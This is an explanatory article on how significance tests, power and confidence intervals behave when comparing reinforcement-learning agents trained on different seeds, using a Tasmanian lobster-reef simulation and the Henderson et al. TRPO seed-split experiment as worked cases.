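# Why significance tests on simulation seeds can mislead comparisons of agents

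## Runs, seeds and what a significance test asks

Researchers usually compare learning agents in simulation. They train each algorithm from scratch several times, score the resulting agents, and then decide whether a difference between two small sets of scores comes from the algorithms or from chance variation between runs. Many use a significance test to make that decision.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) work through a typical case. They trained two variants of one algorithm to control Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot used as a standard test. The first variant explores by adding noise to the agent's actions, and the second by adding noise to the parameters of its neural network. Over five training runs each, the first averaged 3,523 points and the second 4,905, a lead of almost 40%. But runs of the same variant also differed, with standard deviations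 of 1,341 and 990 points, so the lead is about as large as the scatter within a single variant, and ten such results are not enough to tell which variant is better.

### Why two runs of one algorithm differ

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment, for instance a game. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action; the environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

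$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

In most current work, the policy comes from a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. After training, researchers have the agent attempt the task several times (evaluation episodes) and average the results into one score.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes agents from algorithms. An agent is an individual, like one rat in a maze, while an algorithm is a process that produces agents and is comparable to the rat's subspecies. One run, a complete training from scratch, yields one agent and one score. A claim that algorithm A beats algorithm B is therefore about all the agents that A and B would produce, but the researcher has seen perhaps five from each.

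Chance enters a run in several places, mostly through a random number generator. The seed is the number that starts the generator. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) wrote a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns Atari games from the screen image, and used fixed seeds to control every random choice. Five runs on Breakout ended with exactly the same score. To measure the sources of chance separately, they then let one vary at a time and trained five agents for each.

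| What varied between the five runs | Standard deviation of final scores, as a share of their mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Which stored experiences the network trained on at each step | 6.7% |
| Small numerical differences on the graphics processor | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 16.9% |
| Randomness in the game itself | 37.7% |
| Initial weights of the network | 43.6% |

With five runs per row, the ranking is rough. Nagarajan and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the spread caused by initial weights from the spread caused by exploration, and the agents in the randomised game scored far lower on average, which inflates their percentage. The graphics processor's row is surprising because its errors are tiny. But an agent generates its own training data, so a small difference eventually changes an action, which changes what the agent observes next and therefore what it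 learns.

Using the same seed does not always give the same result. One deterministic program produced different learning curves on two machines. *ERRAND* (2026), which studies how agents maintain their memory, notes that a seed fixes the simulated world, but the servers that run the model still sample unpredictably. In *Memory or a Clock?*, by contrast, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) repeated six runs of small networks on a laptop processor and reproduced the earlier weights bit for bit. Even then, knowing exactly what one seed produces does not help predict what another will produce.

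### From scores to a test

The usual way to handle this is to treat an algorithm's score as a random variable with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Each run is one draw from it. From $n$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the researcher estimates the two quantities by

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Asking which algorithm is better then means asking which has the higher $\mu$. Comparing means is a choice, and a mean can hide large differences between runs. Patterson and colleagues found that deep Q-learning on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld fails badly in about 5% of runs. A sample of ten runs will contain no failures about 60% of the time, and a researcher with such a sample will overestimate the mean and underestimate the spread.

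A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two algorithms have exactly the same mean score. Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different spreads, divides the observed difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}, \qquad
\nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{n_1^2(n_1-1)}+\dfrac{s_2^4}{n_2^2(n_2-1)}}.$$

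The second quantity, the degrees of freedom, sets the width of the bell-shaped curve that $t$ follows under the null hypothesis, and fewer runs mean a wider curve. In the Half-Cheetah example, the difference (second variant minus first) is 1382 points and its standard error is about 745, so $t = 1382/745 \approx 1.85$. The test has about 7.4 degrees of freedom.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is about 0.10. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that every other assumption behind the calculation must hold too, including that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small. Textbooks often omit this condition. Researchers call a difference significant when p falls below a threshold $\alpha$, usually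 0.05, which they should fix in advance. If the null hypothesis and the other assumptions hold, a test at the 0.05 threshold will still report a significant difference, a false positive, in 5% of experiments.

The Half-Cheetah lead was not significant, but this is weak evidence that the algorithms perform equally well, because the test had little power. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues calculated that with five runs per algorithm, a one-sided test would miss a true gap of 1,382 points about 51% of the time. With ten runs of each of the same algorithms, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, $t$ rose to about 2.8, and the difference was significant.

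A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of significant or not significant. For the five-run comparison, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −360 to 3,130 points, so the data are consistent with a small loss, no change or a gain of nearly 90%. If the experiment were repeated many times and the assumptions held, 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference, though any particular interval either contains it or does not. The interval narrows as runs are added, whereas the standard deviation settles at its true value, so error bars showing one mean something different from error bars showing the other. The interval also spans more standard errors when there are few runs. For one algorithm's mean, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way with three runs, 2.26 with ten and 1.96 with a thousand.

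The effect size is the size of the difference, which is 1,382 points in raw form. The raw figure is easier to judge if one knows what a point is worth. The standardised effect size shows how large the difference is relative to the variation between runs. Dividing the difference by the typical standard deviation between runs, about 1,180 points here, gives 1.2.

Researchers who doubt that scores follow a bell curve can use the bootstrap. They draw $n$ scores at random from each algorithm's $n$ observed scores, with replacement, so some scores repeat and others are left out. They compute the difference between the two new averages, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) builds its intervals this way, from 50,000 resamples of 50 training seeds. The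 bootstrap only resamples existing runs, so it needs a fair number of them. The choice of test matters most when there are few runs. On the ten Half-Cheetah scores, the bootstrap interval excluded zero, although Welch's test had found no significant difference in the same data.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Power depends on the number of runs, so researchers can turn the calculation round and ask how many runs they need. With $n$ runs per algorithm and a common standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A true difference $\Delta$ has to lie far enough from zero to clear the significance threshold, which takes $z_\alpha$ standard errors, and then further still so that it clears the threshold reliably, which takes another $z_\beta$. Setting $\Delta = (z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

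$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on training language models by reinforcement learning, uses the same formula and constants.

Reveron-Fonseca's experiment gives realistic values for $\sigma$. Agents with and without memory searched small grid worlds for a ball, and their success rates over 30 runs each had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 percentage points. With $\sigma = 8.5$, detecting a true gap of 20 points requires $15.68 \times 72.25/400 \approx 2.8$, so 3 runs per algorithm. The number of runs roughly quadruples each time the gap halves, so a gap of 10 points requires 12 runs and a gap of 5 points requires 46. A gap of 1 point requires 1,133. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer,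 Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) reach the same formula for physical robots, with randomly drawn furniture scenes in place of training runs, and point out that small differences between strong systems therefore take very many trials to detect.

Two methods can reduce the number of runs needed, though they saved few in the grid worlds. One is to train both algorithms on the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), this helps when seeds that give one algorithm a high score tend to do the same for the other, and does no harm when the scores are unrelated. Reveron-Fonseca's paired design needed 43 seeds for a 5-point gap, compared with the 46 above. The other method is to evaluate each trained agent more thoroughly. Averaging three evaluations per agent instead of one reduced the 43 to 36. More evaluations cannot reduce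 the number much further, because they make each trained agent's score more precise but don't reduce the variation between training runs.

The formula also tends to underestimate somewhat how many runs are needed. It uses the bell curve for large samples, and it needs a value for $\sigma$, which usually comes from a small pilot. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the effect is 0.9 standard deviations and a pilot of five runs underestimates $\sigma$ by 40%, so the researcher plans 7 runs when 17 are needed.

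### What a p-value leaves out

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. Estimating that chance also requires knowing how often such hypotheses are true to begin with. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 modifications to an algorithm, 10 of which help, using a significance threshold of 0.05 and 50% power. About 5 of the useful modifications will give significant results, and so will 4 or 5 of the 90 useless ones. Nearly half of the significant results will then be false positives.

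A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference. In examples from Greenland and colleagues, a difference of 3 gives p = 0.13 when the standard error is 2, and p = 0.003 when the standard error is 1. A difference of 12 with a standard error of 4 also gives p = 0.003. More runs shrink the standard error, so an experimenter can change the p-value without changing either algorithm.

These misreadings are common among people with statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the misreadings in every group, including researchers and statisticians. In one of the surveys, 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed that a significant result means the effect is important.

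Comparisons of agents are therefore prone to two opposite errors. The first is mistaking noise for a difference when runs are few. Suppose two algorithms are identical, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 8.5 points. With three runs each, their averages will differ by 5 points or more nearly half the time, and a reader who compares only the averages will see progress. Welch's test would prevent most of these false claims, but with so few runs and that much spread, an observed gap must reach about 19 points to be significant. The test will therefore usually miss a real 5-point improvement, and when it does detect one, the improvement will look almost four times its true size.

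The second error is to mistake a trivial difference for an important one when there are many runs. Two different programs almost never have exactly the same mean score, so the null hypothesis is usually false. At the same spread, a true gap of half a point would be significant four times out of five with about 4,500 runs per algorithm, and an experimenter can easily run that many in a fast simulation. A small difference can also be significant with far fewer runs. On 20 paired seeds, Reveron-Fonseca's agent with memory beat a memory-free agent that could read the time step by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.0 and a corrected p-value of 0.041. The plan written before those runs had required a difference of 15 points, and the paper recorded the hypothesis as not supported.

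## A lobster reef model with 24,000 simulations

Ecologists often run thousands of simulations, and in one of their models a difference that the modellers could hardly see gave a p-value below $10^{-15}$. The model describes rocky reefs off eastern Tasmania, which either carry dense seaweed or are "barrens", bare rock where the long-spined sea urchin has eaten the seaweed. Only large rock lobsters can eat these urchins, and fishing removes the large lobsters. Marzloff, Johnson and colleagues built the model to help managers judge which measures would protect the seaweed or bring it back (*Sensitivity analysis and pattern-oriented validation of TRITON*, 2013).

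Each simulation follows seaweed, urchins and lobsters on one patch of reef for 50 years, in two-week steps. The program draws parameters such as the fishing rate from plausible ranges, and the number of young urchins and lobsters that settle each year varies randomly. The modellers also had to choose a feeding rule, which sets how many urchins a lobster eats at a given urchin density. Ecologists use three standard rules. In type I, consumption rises in proportion to the number of urchins. In type II, it levels off, because a lobster needs time to handle each urchin. In type III, it rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off.

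To see whether the choice mattered, the team ran 8,000 simulations with each rule. They had chosen that number to measure how strongly each of the model's 16 parameters influenced the results, not to compare the rules. Preliminary trials had shown that 500 simulations per parameter were enough for that purpose. The team condensed the final state of each reef into two scores, which captured 87.4% of the variation, and compared the three rules with a multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which tests whether groups have the same averages on several measures at once. The result was $F = 67.5$ with 2 and 23,997 degrees of freedom, and $p < 10^{-15}$.

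However, when the team plotted the scores, the three sets of points looked much the same. In the project's full report, *Rebuilding Ecosystem Resilience*, Johnson, Ling and colleagues (2013) attributed the tiny p-value to the very large number of simulations. They judged that the feeding rule had little influence and adopted type III, which agrees best with field observations of similar predators.

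The reported numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the size of the effect. In a one-way analysis of variance, $F$ compares the variation between group averages, $B$, with the variation among runs in the same group, $W$, each divided by its degrees of freedom. With three groups,

$$F = \frac{B/2}{W/\nu}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \eta^2 = \frac{B}{B+W} = \frac{2F}{2F+\nu} = \frac{135}{24{,}132} \approx 0.0056,$$

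where $\nu = 23{,}997$. The feeding rule accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in the final state of the reef. Parameter values, starting conditions and chance account for the rest. This is an approximation, because the test was multivariate and the formula is for a single score.

### Two objections to the test

White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) use the reef model as their main example in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. They think the modellers were right to disregard the p-value, and they wonder whether a reviewer had demanded the test. They make two objections to such tests.

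One is that the experimenter sets the power. In a field study, each extra plot or animal costs money, so samples stay small and an effect usually has to be fairly large to reach significance. Statistical significance then goes roughly together with practical importance. A modeller can get another thousand runs by leaving the computer on, and the connection breaks. In the reef example it is easy to see how this works, because with three groups the p-value of a one-way test has an exact short form:

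$$p = (1-\eta^2)^{\nu/2}.$$

If the lobsters' behavior and the share of variance (0.56%) stay the same, the p-value still falls as the number of simulations grows. It would be about 0.43 with 100 simulations per rule and about 0.0002 with 1,000, and it is near $10^{-29}$ with the 8,000 that the team ran.

The other objection is that the null hypothesis is known to be false before anyone runs the model. The modellers programmed three different feeding rules, and earlier mathematical work had shown that such rules produce different dynamics. If the test had found no significant difference, the only explanation would have been too few runs. White and colleagues contrast this with a field experiment in which ecologists randomly assign plots to treatments, where a treatment might plausibly have no effect. They find the null hypothesis much less believable in observational studies, such as one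 that tested whether logged and unlogged forests have the same density of trees.

White and colleagues still consider analysis of variance a convenient way to divide up variation among several causes, provided modellers ignore the p-values and leave them out of the paper. Their example of good practice is a study of fish and invertebrate larvae drifting in the Baltic Sea. The researchers simulated 216 combinations of spawning season, depth and other factors, three times each, and used analysis of variance to find which factor changed the drifting distance most. White and colleagues also accept significance tests when the simulation stands in for a planned field study. An ecologist might simulate a fish population with a known decline, add measurement error, and count how often a survey of a given size would detect the decline. The ecologist already knows that the null hypothesis is false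 and wants to find out whether the survey is large enough.

Reviewers can press researchers to report p-values. One of the team had worked on a study of seven marine food-web models that reported how strongly various indicators correlated with the state of the ecosystem. The study left out p-values because, with so many simulations, even useless correlations would be significant. A reviewer objected that without p-values the paper might report spurious correlations. The researchers won that argument, but White and colleagues suspect that others give in to such requests.

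### Was the reef effect small?

In the social sciences, Klaus Troitzsch independently reached the same view about effect sizes. *Simulation Experiments and Significance Tests* (Troitzsch, 2014) works through two simple artificial worlds, one of which also has an exact mathematical solution. Troitzsch argues that the size of an effect is the interesting result of a simulation, since readers learn little from knowing only that the effect exists. He adds that simulation outputs often do not follow a bell curve, so their whole distribution matters much more than a test on the means, a point White and colleagues mention only briefly. A companion chapter, *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, makes the same case against the many social simulation papers that report only that an effect is significant.

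The distribution of outcomes matters in the reef model because simulated reefs tend to end up either covered in seaweed or bare, and an average over many reefs may describe hardly any of them. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues rejected average community composition as a way to check the model against real reefs.

It also makes the 0.6% harder to interpret. A share of 0.56% among three equal groups means that the two most different rules are 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations apart, depending on where the third one lies. That is a small effect by the usual conventions. But suppose, to simplify, that the score recorded only whether a reef ended as barrens, and that about half of them did. The standard deviation would then be 50 percentage points, and the probability of losing the seaweed would differ by 8 or 9 percentage points between the two most different feeding rules, which might matter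 to a fisheries manager.

The spread in the denominator is also unusually wide. The 8,000 simulations differ in fishing pressure, urchin numbers and everything else the modellers were unsure of, and almost any single change looks minor compared with all that variation. A standardised effect size can therefore be small because the effect is small or because the experimenter varied many other things.

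The team's judgement may still have been right, and they had other evidence for it. The two parameters that set the shape of the feeding rule influenced the results no more than most of the other 14, and far less than fishing or the supply of young urchins. But that evidence was more about changes within a rule than the choice between rules, and for that choice readers have to trust the modellers' visual comparison of three clouds of points. White and colleagues would have preferred the team to decide beforehand how large a change would matter ecologically, perhaps as a percentage of some baseline, and then to measure the difference between the rules. The team already had a suitable measure, since elsewhere in the project they counted a reef as barren when seaweed covered less than 10% of it. A manager could have used an estimate of how much the probability of that outcome differed between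 rules, and with 8,000 simulations per rule, the team could have estimated it to within about 1.5 percentage points.

### The same arithmetic for two agents

The link between runs and p-values is even simpler for two algorithms. Suppose each has $n$ runs and both have the same standard deviation $s$. The standard error of the difference is then $s\sqrt{2/n}$, as in the sample-size formula. Writing $d$ for the standardised effect size, $(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2)/s$, gives

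$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s\sqrt{2/n}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}.$$

The first factor, $d$, depends on the algorithms and the task, while the second depends only on the number of runs. A hundred times as many runs makes $t$ ten times as large. The p-value changes much faster, because the tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$. Here $t^2/2 = d^2n/4$, so p falls roughly exponentially with the number of runs.

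Suppose two algorithms have mean returns of 3,000 and 3,030, with a standard deviation of 300 between runs, so that $d = 0.1$. The results below assume that the observed difference equals the true difference each time.

| Runs of each algorithm | $t$ | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.83 | −252 to 312 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.48 | −54 to 114 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.025 | 4 to 56 |
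| 10,000 | 7.07 | about $10^{-12}$ | 22 to 38 |

The better algorithm leads by 30 points, or 1%, in every row. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random run of the better algorithm also beats a random run of the other about 53% of the time in every row. An experimenter could even choose the number of runs to get a desired p-value. If the observed difference stays at 30 points, about 770 runs of each algorithm give $p = 0.05$, about 2,170 give $p = 0.001$, and about 4,790 give $p = 0.000001$.

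In real experiments, unlike in the table, the observed difference varies around the true one. With 1,000 runs of each algorithm, the standard error of the difference is 13 points, so one experiment might show a lead of 15 points and the next a lead of 45. The result would be significant in about 61% of experiments. With ten runs of each, the standard error is 134 points, and the worse algorithm would have the higher average in about 41% of experiments.

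### Can the true difference be zero?

All this assumes that there is a real difference. If the true difference is zero, the observed $d$ tends to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the factor $\sqrt{n/2}$ grows at the same rate, so the two cancel. As long as the experimenter fixes $n$ in advance and the test's assumptions hold, p is then equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so the 5% false positive rate is the same with ten runs as with ten thousand. Dennis and colleagues, in *Model Misspecification and Statistical Inference*, see this constant error rate as the central difficulty in interpreting such tests, because it leaves unclear what would count as evidence for the null hypothesis. Fixing $n$ matters because an experimenter who keeps adding runs until p is small can get a significant result from two identical algorithms.

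The first objection of White and colleagues depends on the second. An experimenter can reach any p-value by running more simulations only if the null hypothesis is false, and they think it is false because the modeller wrote different code for each condition. But different code can produce the same results. For example, two sorting programs can work in completely different ways and return the same list. If fishing removed every large lobster from the simulated reef, the feeding rule would have nothing to act on, and the three versions of the model would agree on average.

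The null hypothesis can also be exactly true in comparisons of agents. A programmer who rewrites part of an algorithm to make it faster, without meaning to change what it learns, has good reason to test that hypothesis. Two algorithms that always reach the maximum score also have exactly the same mean. But these are special cases. When two algorithms update their networks differently, on a task that neither has mastered, White and colleagues are right that nobody needs a test to know that the difference isn't zero.

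Even when an exact tie between two algorithms was never credible, a significant result in a two-sided test is evidence about which one is better. That can be hard to tell from a few runs. In the example above, the worse algorithm comes out ahead in 41% of experiments with ten runs of each, but in only about 1% of experiments with 1,000. A confidence interval that excludes zero gives the same evidence and also estimates the size of the difference, so the p-value is informative but redundant.

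Some researchers would rather keep the test and control the number of runs. Secchi and Seri reviewed studies that simulate organisations as many simple, interacting individuals, and found that most had too little power and a few had too much. They recommend choosing enough runs for a power of at least 0.95 at a significance threshold of 0.01. The sample-size formula for two means then gives about 143 runs per algorithm to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 3,560 to detect a tenth of one.

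A power analysis would prevent the problem in the reef example, where the number of simulations had nothing to do with the comparison. But researchers must first decide how large a difference is worth detecting. Once they have, they can compare the confidence interval with that difference directly, and the p-value adds little.

### A model fitted to one day's data

Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig make a different criticism in *Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples* (2018). They accept White and colleagues' arithmetic but think the main problem is that a simulated sample differs in kind from a sample of observations. Each new observation adds a fact about the world, whereas each new run of a model only works out more of what the modeller has already assumed. They reviewed simulation papers from 2012 to 2018, on subjects from emergency departments to shipping, and found researchers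 treating the two kinds of sample the same way without discussing the difference.

They point out first that confidence intervals, the usual remedy, also shrink as runs are added, and eventually become absurdly narrow. The last row of the table above is a fair example, but the interval there is more useful than they allow. A reader can see from an interval of 22 to 38 points that the lead is small, but not from a p-value of $10^{-12}$. Their objection is much stronger when people take the interval to describe something outside the simulation.

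To show this, they draw two samples of 50 numbers from the same bell curve. A standard test finds no difference between the samples, as it should. They then model each sample as a bell curve with that sample's mean and spread, and generate new data from both models. The test still finds no difference with 50 numbers from each model, but it finds one with 500 from each.

Two averages of 50 numbers typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations through luck alone, and models built from those two samples preserve the difference. With 50 new numbers from each model, the standard error of the difference is also 0.2, so the difference is hard to distinguish from noise. With 500, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the difference is easy to detect. The models really do differ, but that doesn't show that the two original samples came from different sources.

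In their other example, a barber is thinking of enlarging his shop. He takes on an applicant for one trial day, measures how long the customers take, and builds a small queueing model from that day's figures. The larger shop will be profitable only if two barbers can serve more than 1.8 times as many customers as one. He runs the model 1,000 times, compares the results with 1,000 of his own records from earlier years, and rejects the hypothesis that the increase is a factor of 1.8 or less ($p = 0.001$), so he hires the applicant.

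But he has seen the applicant work for only one day. If the customers that day were unusually easy, all 1,000 runs contain the same error, and another million would too. An effect size or confidence interval calculated from those runs would be just as wrong as the p-value. Hofmann and colleagues differ here from White and colleagues, whose advice to report effect sizes would not have helped the barber, because he needed to see the applicant work on more days.

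Hofmann and colleagues call the barber's problem an epistemic limit, meaning that the data behind a model limit what we can learn from its runs, however many there are. They also describe a variational limit, the number of distinct runs a model can produce. A model with no randomness has a limit of one. A simple model with a poor random number generator that repeats after 500 numbers might have a limit of 500, and the 501st run would be a copy of an earlier one. Modern generators take far longer to repeat, but a complicated model can still produce only a few distinct outcomes without its builder noticing. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that modellers publish the data they used to check a model and show how its output changes between 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs.

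They also offer a case where significance tests on enormous samples make sense, which is the testing of random number generators. Specialists test generators on samples of up to 100 million numbers, because a good generator deviates from randomness too slightly for a smaller sample to reveal it. They treat p-values as low as $10^{-4}$ as inconclusive and reject a generator only at around $10^{-8}$. The epistemic limit doesn't arise, because the output is compared with a mathematical definition of randomness and not with a fitted data set. The second objection of White and colleagues implies that these tests are pointless, since a generator is a program that imitates chance and the hypothesis that its output is truly random is false from the start. But the testers are looking for tiny deviations, and a large sample is a fault only when the differences it can detect are too small to matter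 for the purpose.

### What extra runs teach about an agent

Comparisons of agents resemble the random number generators in one respect and the barber's shop in another. A researcher who compares two algorithms on a simulated running robot usually first wants to know how they perform on that robot in that simulator. The simulator is then part of the question, and the scores don't depend on data from a trial day. The code already determines the score for every seed, but nobody knows those scores until a computer has trained the agents. The ten-thousandth run is as valid a draw from the algorithm's distribution as the tenth, although it narrows the interval far less.

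The variational limit does sometimes apply, mostly to evaluation. If a game has no randomness and a trained agent always picks the action it rates highest, every evaluation episode is identical, so a hundred episodes give no more information than one. Treating them as a hundred independent scores in a test would produce an unjustifiably small standard error. The same is true of repeating a fully deterministic training run with the same seed, as in the five identical Breakout scores that Nagarajan and colleagues obtained.

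Claims that go beyond the simulator run into the barber's problem. Suppose an algorithm's true lead over a rival differs from task to task, with standard deviation $\tau$, and a researcher draws $m$ tasks at random and trains both algorithms $n$ times on each. The standard error of the average lead, as an estimate for tasks in general, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{mn}}.$$

More runs per task shrink only the second term. With $\sigma = 300$ as before and $\tau = 100$, training each algorithm 10,000 times on one task leaves a standard error of 100 points, nearly all of it from the choice of task. Training each algorithm ten times on each of ten tasks takes a hundredth of the computing and reduces the standard error to 53 points. Even 53 is optimistic, because researchers rarely draw their tasks at random and tend to use ones that other papers have used.

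Transfer to a physical robot is harder still. If the simulator gets the floor's friction slightly wrong, the error is the same for every seed. An algorithm that exploits this error will keep its lead however many simulations are run, and the p-value will keep shrinking, but the lead may disappear on a real floor. Only trials on the real robot can reveal this, and each additional one again takes substantial time and resources.

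## Ten runs of one algorithm that looked like two algorithms

The reef modellers ran 8,000 simulations for each feeding rule, but researchers who trained neural networks by reinforcement learning in the mid-2010s typically ran each algorithm three to five times. Few of them tested whether one algorithm's lead over another could be due to the seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) drew the field's attention to this problem.

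The best-known experiment in "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Henderson et al. trained ten agents on Half-Cheetah with identical settings except for the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves were so far apart that a reader would have taken them for different algorithms. The caption reports a t-test with $t = -9.0916$ and $p = 0.0016$.

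White and colleagues' objection that the null hypothesis is usually false in simulation studies does not apply here. Both groups came from the same program, so the null hypothesis is exactly true and the significant result must be a false positive. But a valid test would give a p-value this small only about once in 600 experiments, so either the researchers were very unlucky or something other than chance produced it.

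### Where the p-value came from

The reported t-statistic and p-value are inconsistent. With five runs per group, an ordinary t-test has 8 degrees of freedom, so $t = -9.09$ would give a p-value of about 0.000017, roughly ninety times smaller than the one in the caption.

A permutation test gives another check, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. It compares the observed difference with the differences from every way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five. The p-value is the fraction that are at least as large. There are 252 divisions, or 126 if the order of the groups doesn't matter. The most extreme split appears twice among the 252, once in each direction, so a two-sided p-value can't be smaller than $2/252 \approx 0.008$. A t-test can give a lower p-value, but only by assuming a bell curve, and even then a $t$ of 9 is hard to reach. If ten scores are spaced like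 ten typical draws from a bell curve, comparing the five best with the five worst gives a $t$ of only about 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.003.

The caption describes the result as an average t-test over the "entire training distribution". Exactly the same $t$ and $p$ had already appeared in a footnote to *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, a 2017 workshop paper by an overlapping team (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues). Their published code includes a script that fits the caption's description. It takes one averaged log file per group, runs a separate Welch's test at every training iteration, and then averages the $t$ values and, separately, the p-values.

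This would explain the mismatch. Early in training, the groups perform about equally, so p is large, but later it is close to zero. If 16 of 5,000 iterations had a p-value of 0.5 and the rest had p-values near zero, the average would be about 0.0016. Another footnote in the workshop paper reports $t = -0.1255$ with $p = 0.2292$. No single test could produce that pair, since a $t$ that small means a p-value of about 0.9. Averaging could, because positive and negative $t$ values cancel, while p-values are never negative.

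An average of valid p-values can be too small by at most a factor of two, however strongly the tests are correlated. The bigger problem is that the script treats training episodes, rather than runs, as observations. When it applies Welch's formula at each iteration, the sample size is the number of episodes in that iteration, about 25 judging by the workshop paper's tables, and $s$ is the standard deviation between episodes of the same agent. The calculation uses neither the number of runs nor the variation between them. The test can therefore show whether these particular agents performed differently, which they did, but not whether the algorithms that produced them differ.

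Pseudoreplication is counting results that depend on each other as if they were independent. It has the same effect here as the extra simulations in the reef model, because anyone could make p smaller by recording more episodes per iteration, without training another agent. Pseudoreplication also occurs in evaluations of language models.

A rough calculation suggests that the split was mildly unlucky, something that might happen once in thirty tries. Islam and colleagues report a standard deviation of around 440 points between episodes. With 25 episodes per group, the standard error of the difference is about 124 points, so a $t$ of 9.09 corresponds to a gap of about 1,130 points. Henderson and colleagues trained five agents with the same implementation of TRPO and found a standard error of 317, which implies a standard deviation of about 710 between runs. If the same figure applies here,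 a gap of 1,130 points between two groups of five runs gives $t \approx 2.5$ and $p \approx 0.04$. Henderson's runs had different settings and probably less training, so this is only a guide.

### How the runs were divided

According to the supplement, Henderson and colleagues split the runs at random. Neither paper states how many splits the researchers tried, and Islam and colleagues say they aimed to find out whether random grouping *can* produce significant differences. This matters because anyone who tries enough splits is certain to find a significant difference. For any ten scores without ties, a permutation test at the 0.05 threshold marks six of the 126 possible splits into two groups of five as significant.

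The researchers also had more than one comparison to choose from. They repeated the exercise on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and with a second algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). For TRPO on Hopper, the averaged p-value was 0.18. The workshop paper gives that number in a footnote, but the later paper gives only the Half-Cheetah result. The workshop paper describes the settings as the best tuned ones and the later paper describes them as the defaults, although the matching digits suggest that the runs were the same.

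The experiment shows that two five-run averages of one algorithm can look like two algorithms. One example is enough to show this, even a selected one. Neither the experiment nor its p-value shows how often this happens. The experiment also doesn't show that significance tests fail on small samples, because the test didn't use runs as its observations. If its assumptions hold, an ordinary t-test on the ten final scores should find a significant difference in roughly 5% of random splits. Checking that takes far more than ten runs. Colas and colleagues later studied how many seeds are enough.

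### Choices that mattered more than the seed

The rest of the paper is better supported. Henderson and colleagues compared settings and implementations using five runs of each, and some of the differences were too large to attribute to seeds.

One factor was the size of the neural networks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO, averaged 2,201 points on Half-Cheetah when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300. The gap is about six standard errors. The researchers found that each update changed the policy about 33 times as much in the larger network, so a learning rate that suited one network was probably wrong for the other. For ACKTR, a fourth algorithm in the study, the size of the policy network made no clear difference on the same task. Its averages for the three sizes tested were between 2,498 and 2,691, with standard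 errors of up to 408. But ACKTR also trains a value network to estimate future rewards, and the size of that network mattered a great deal. The average was 3,018 with two layers of 64 units and 518 with layers of 400 and 300.

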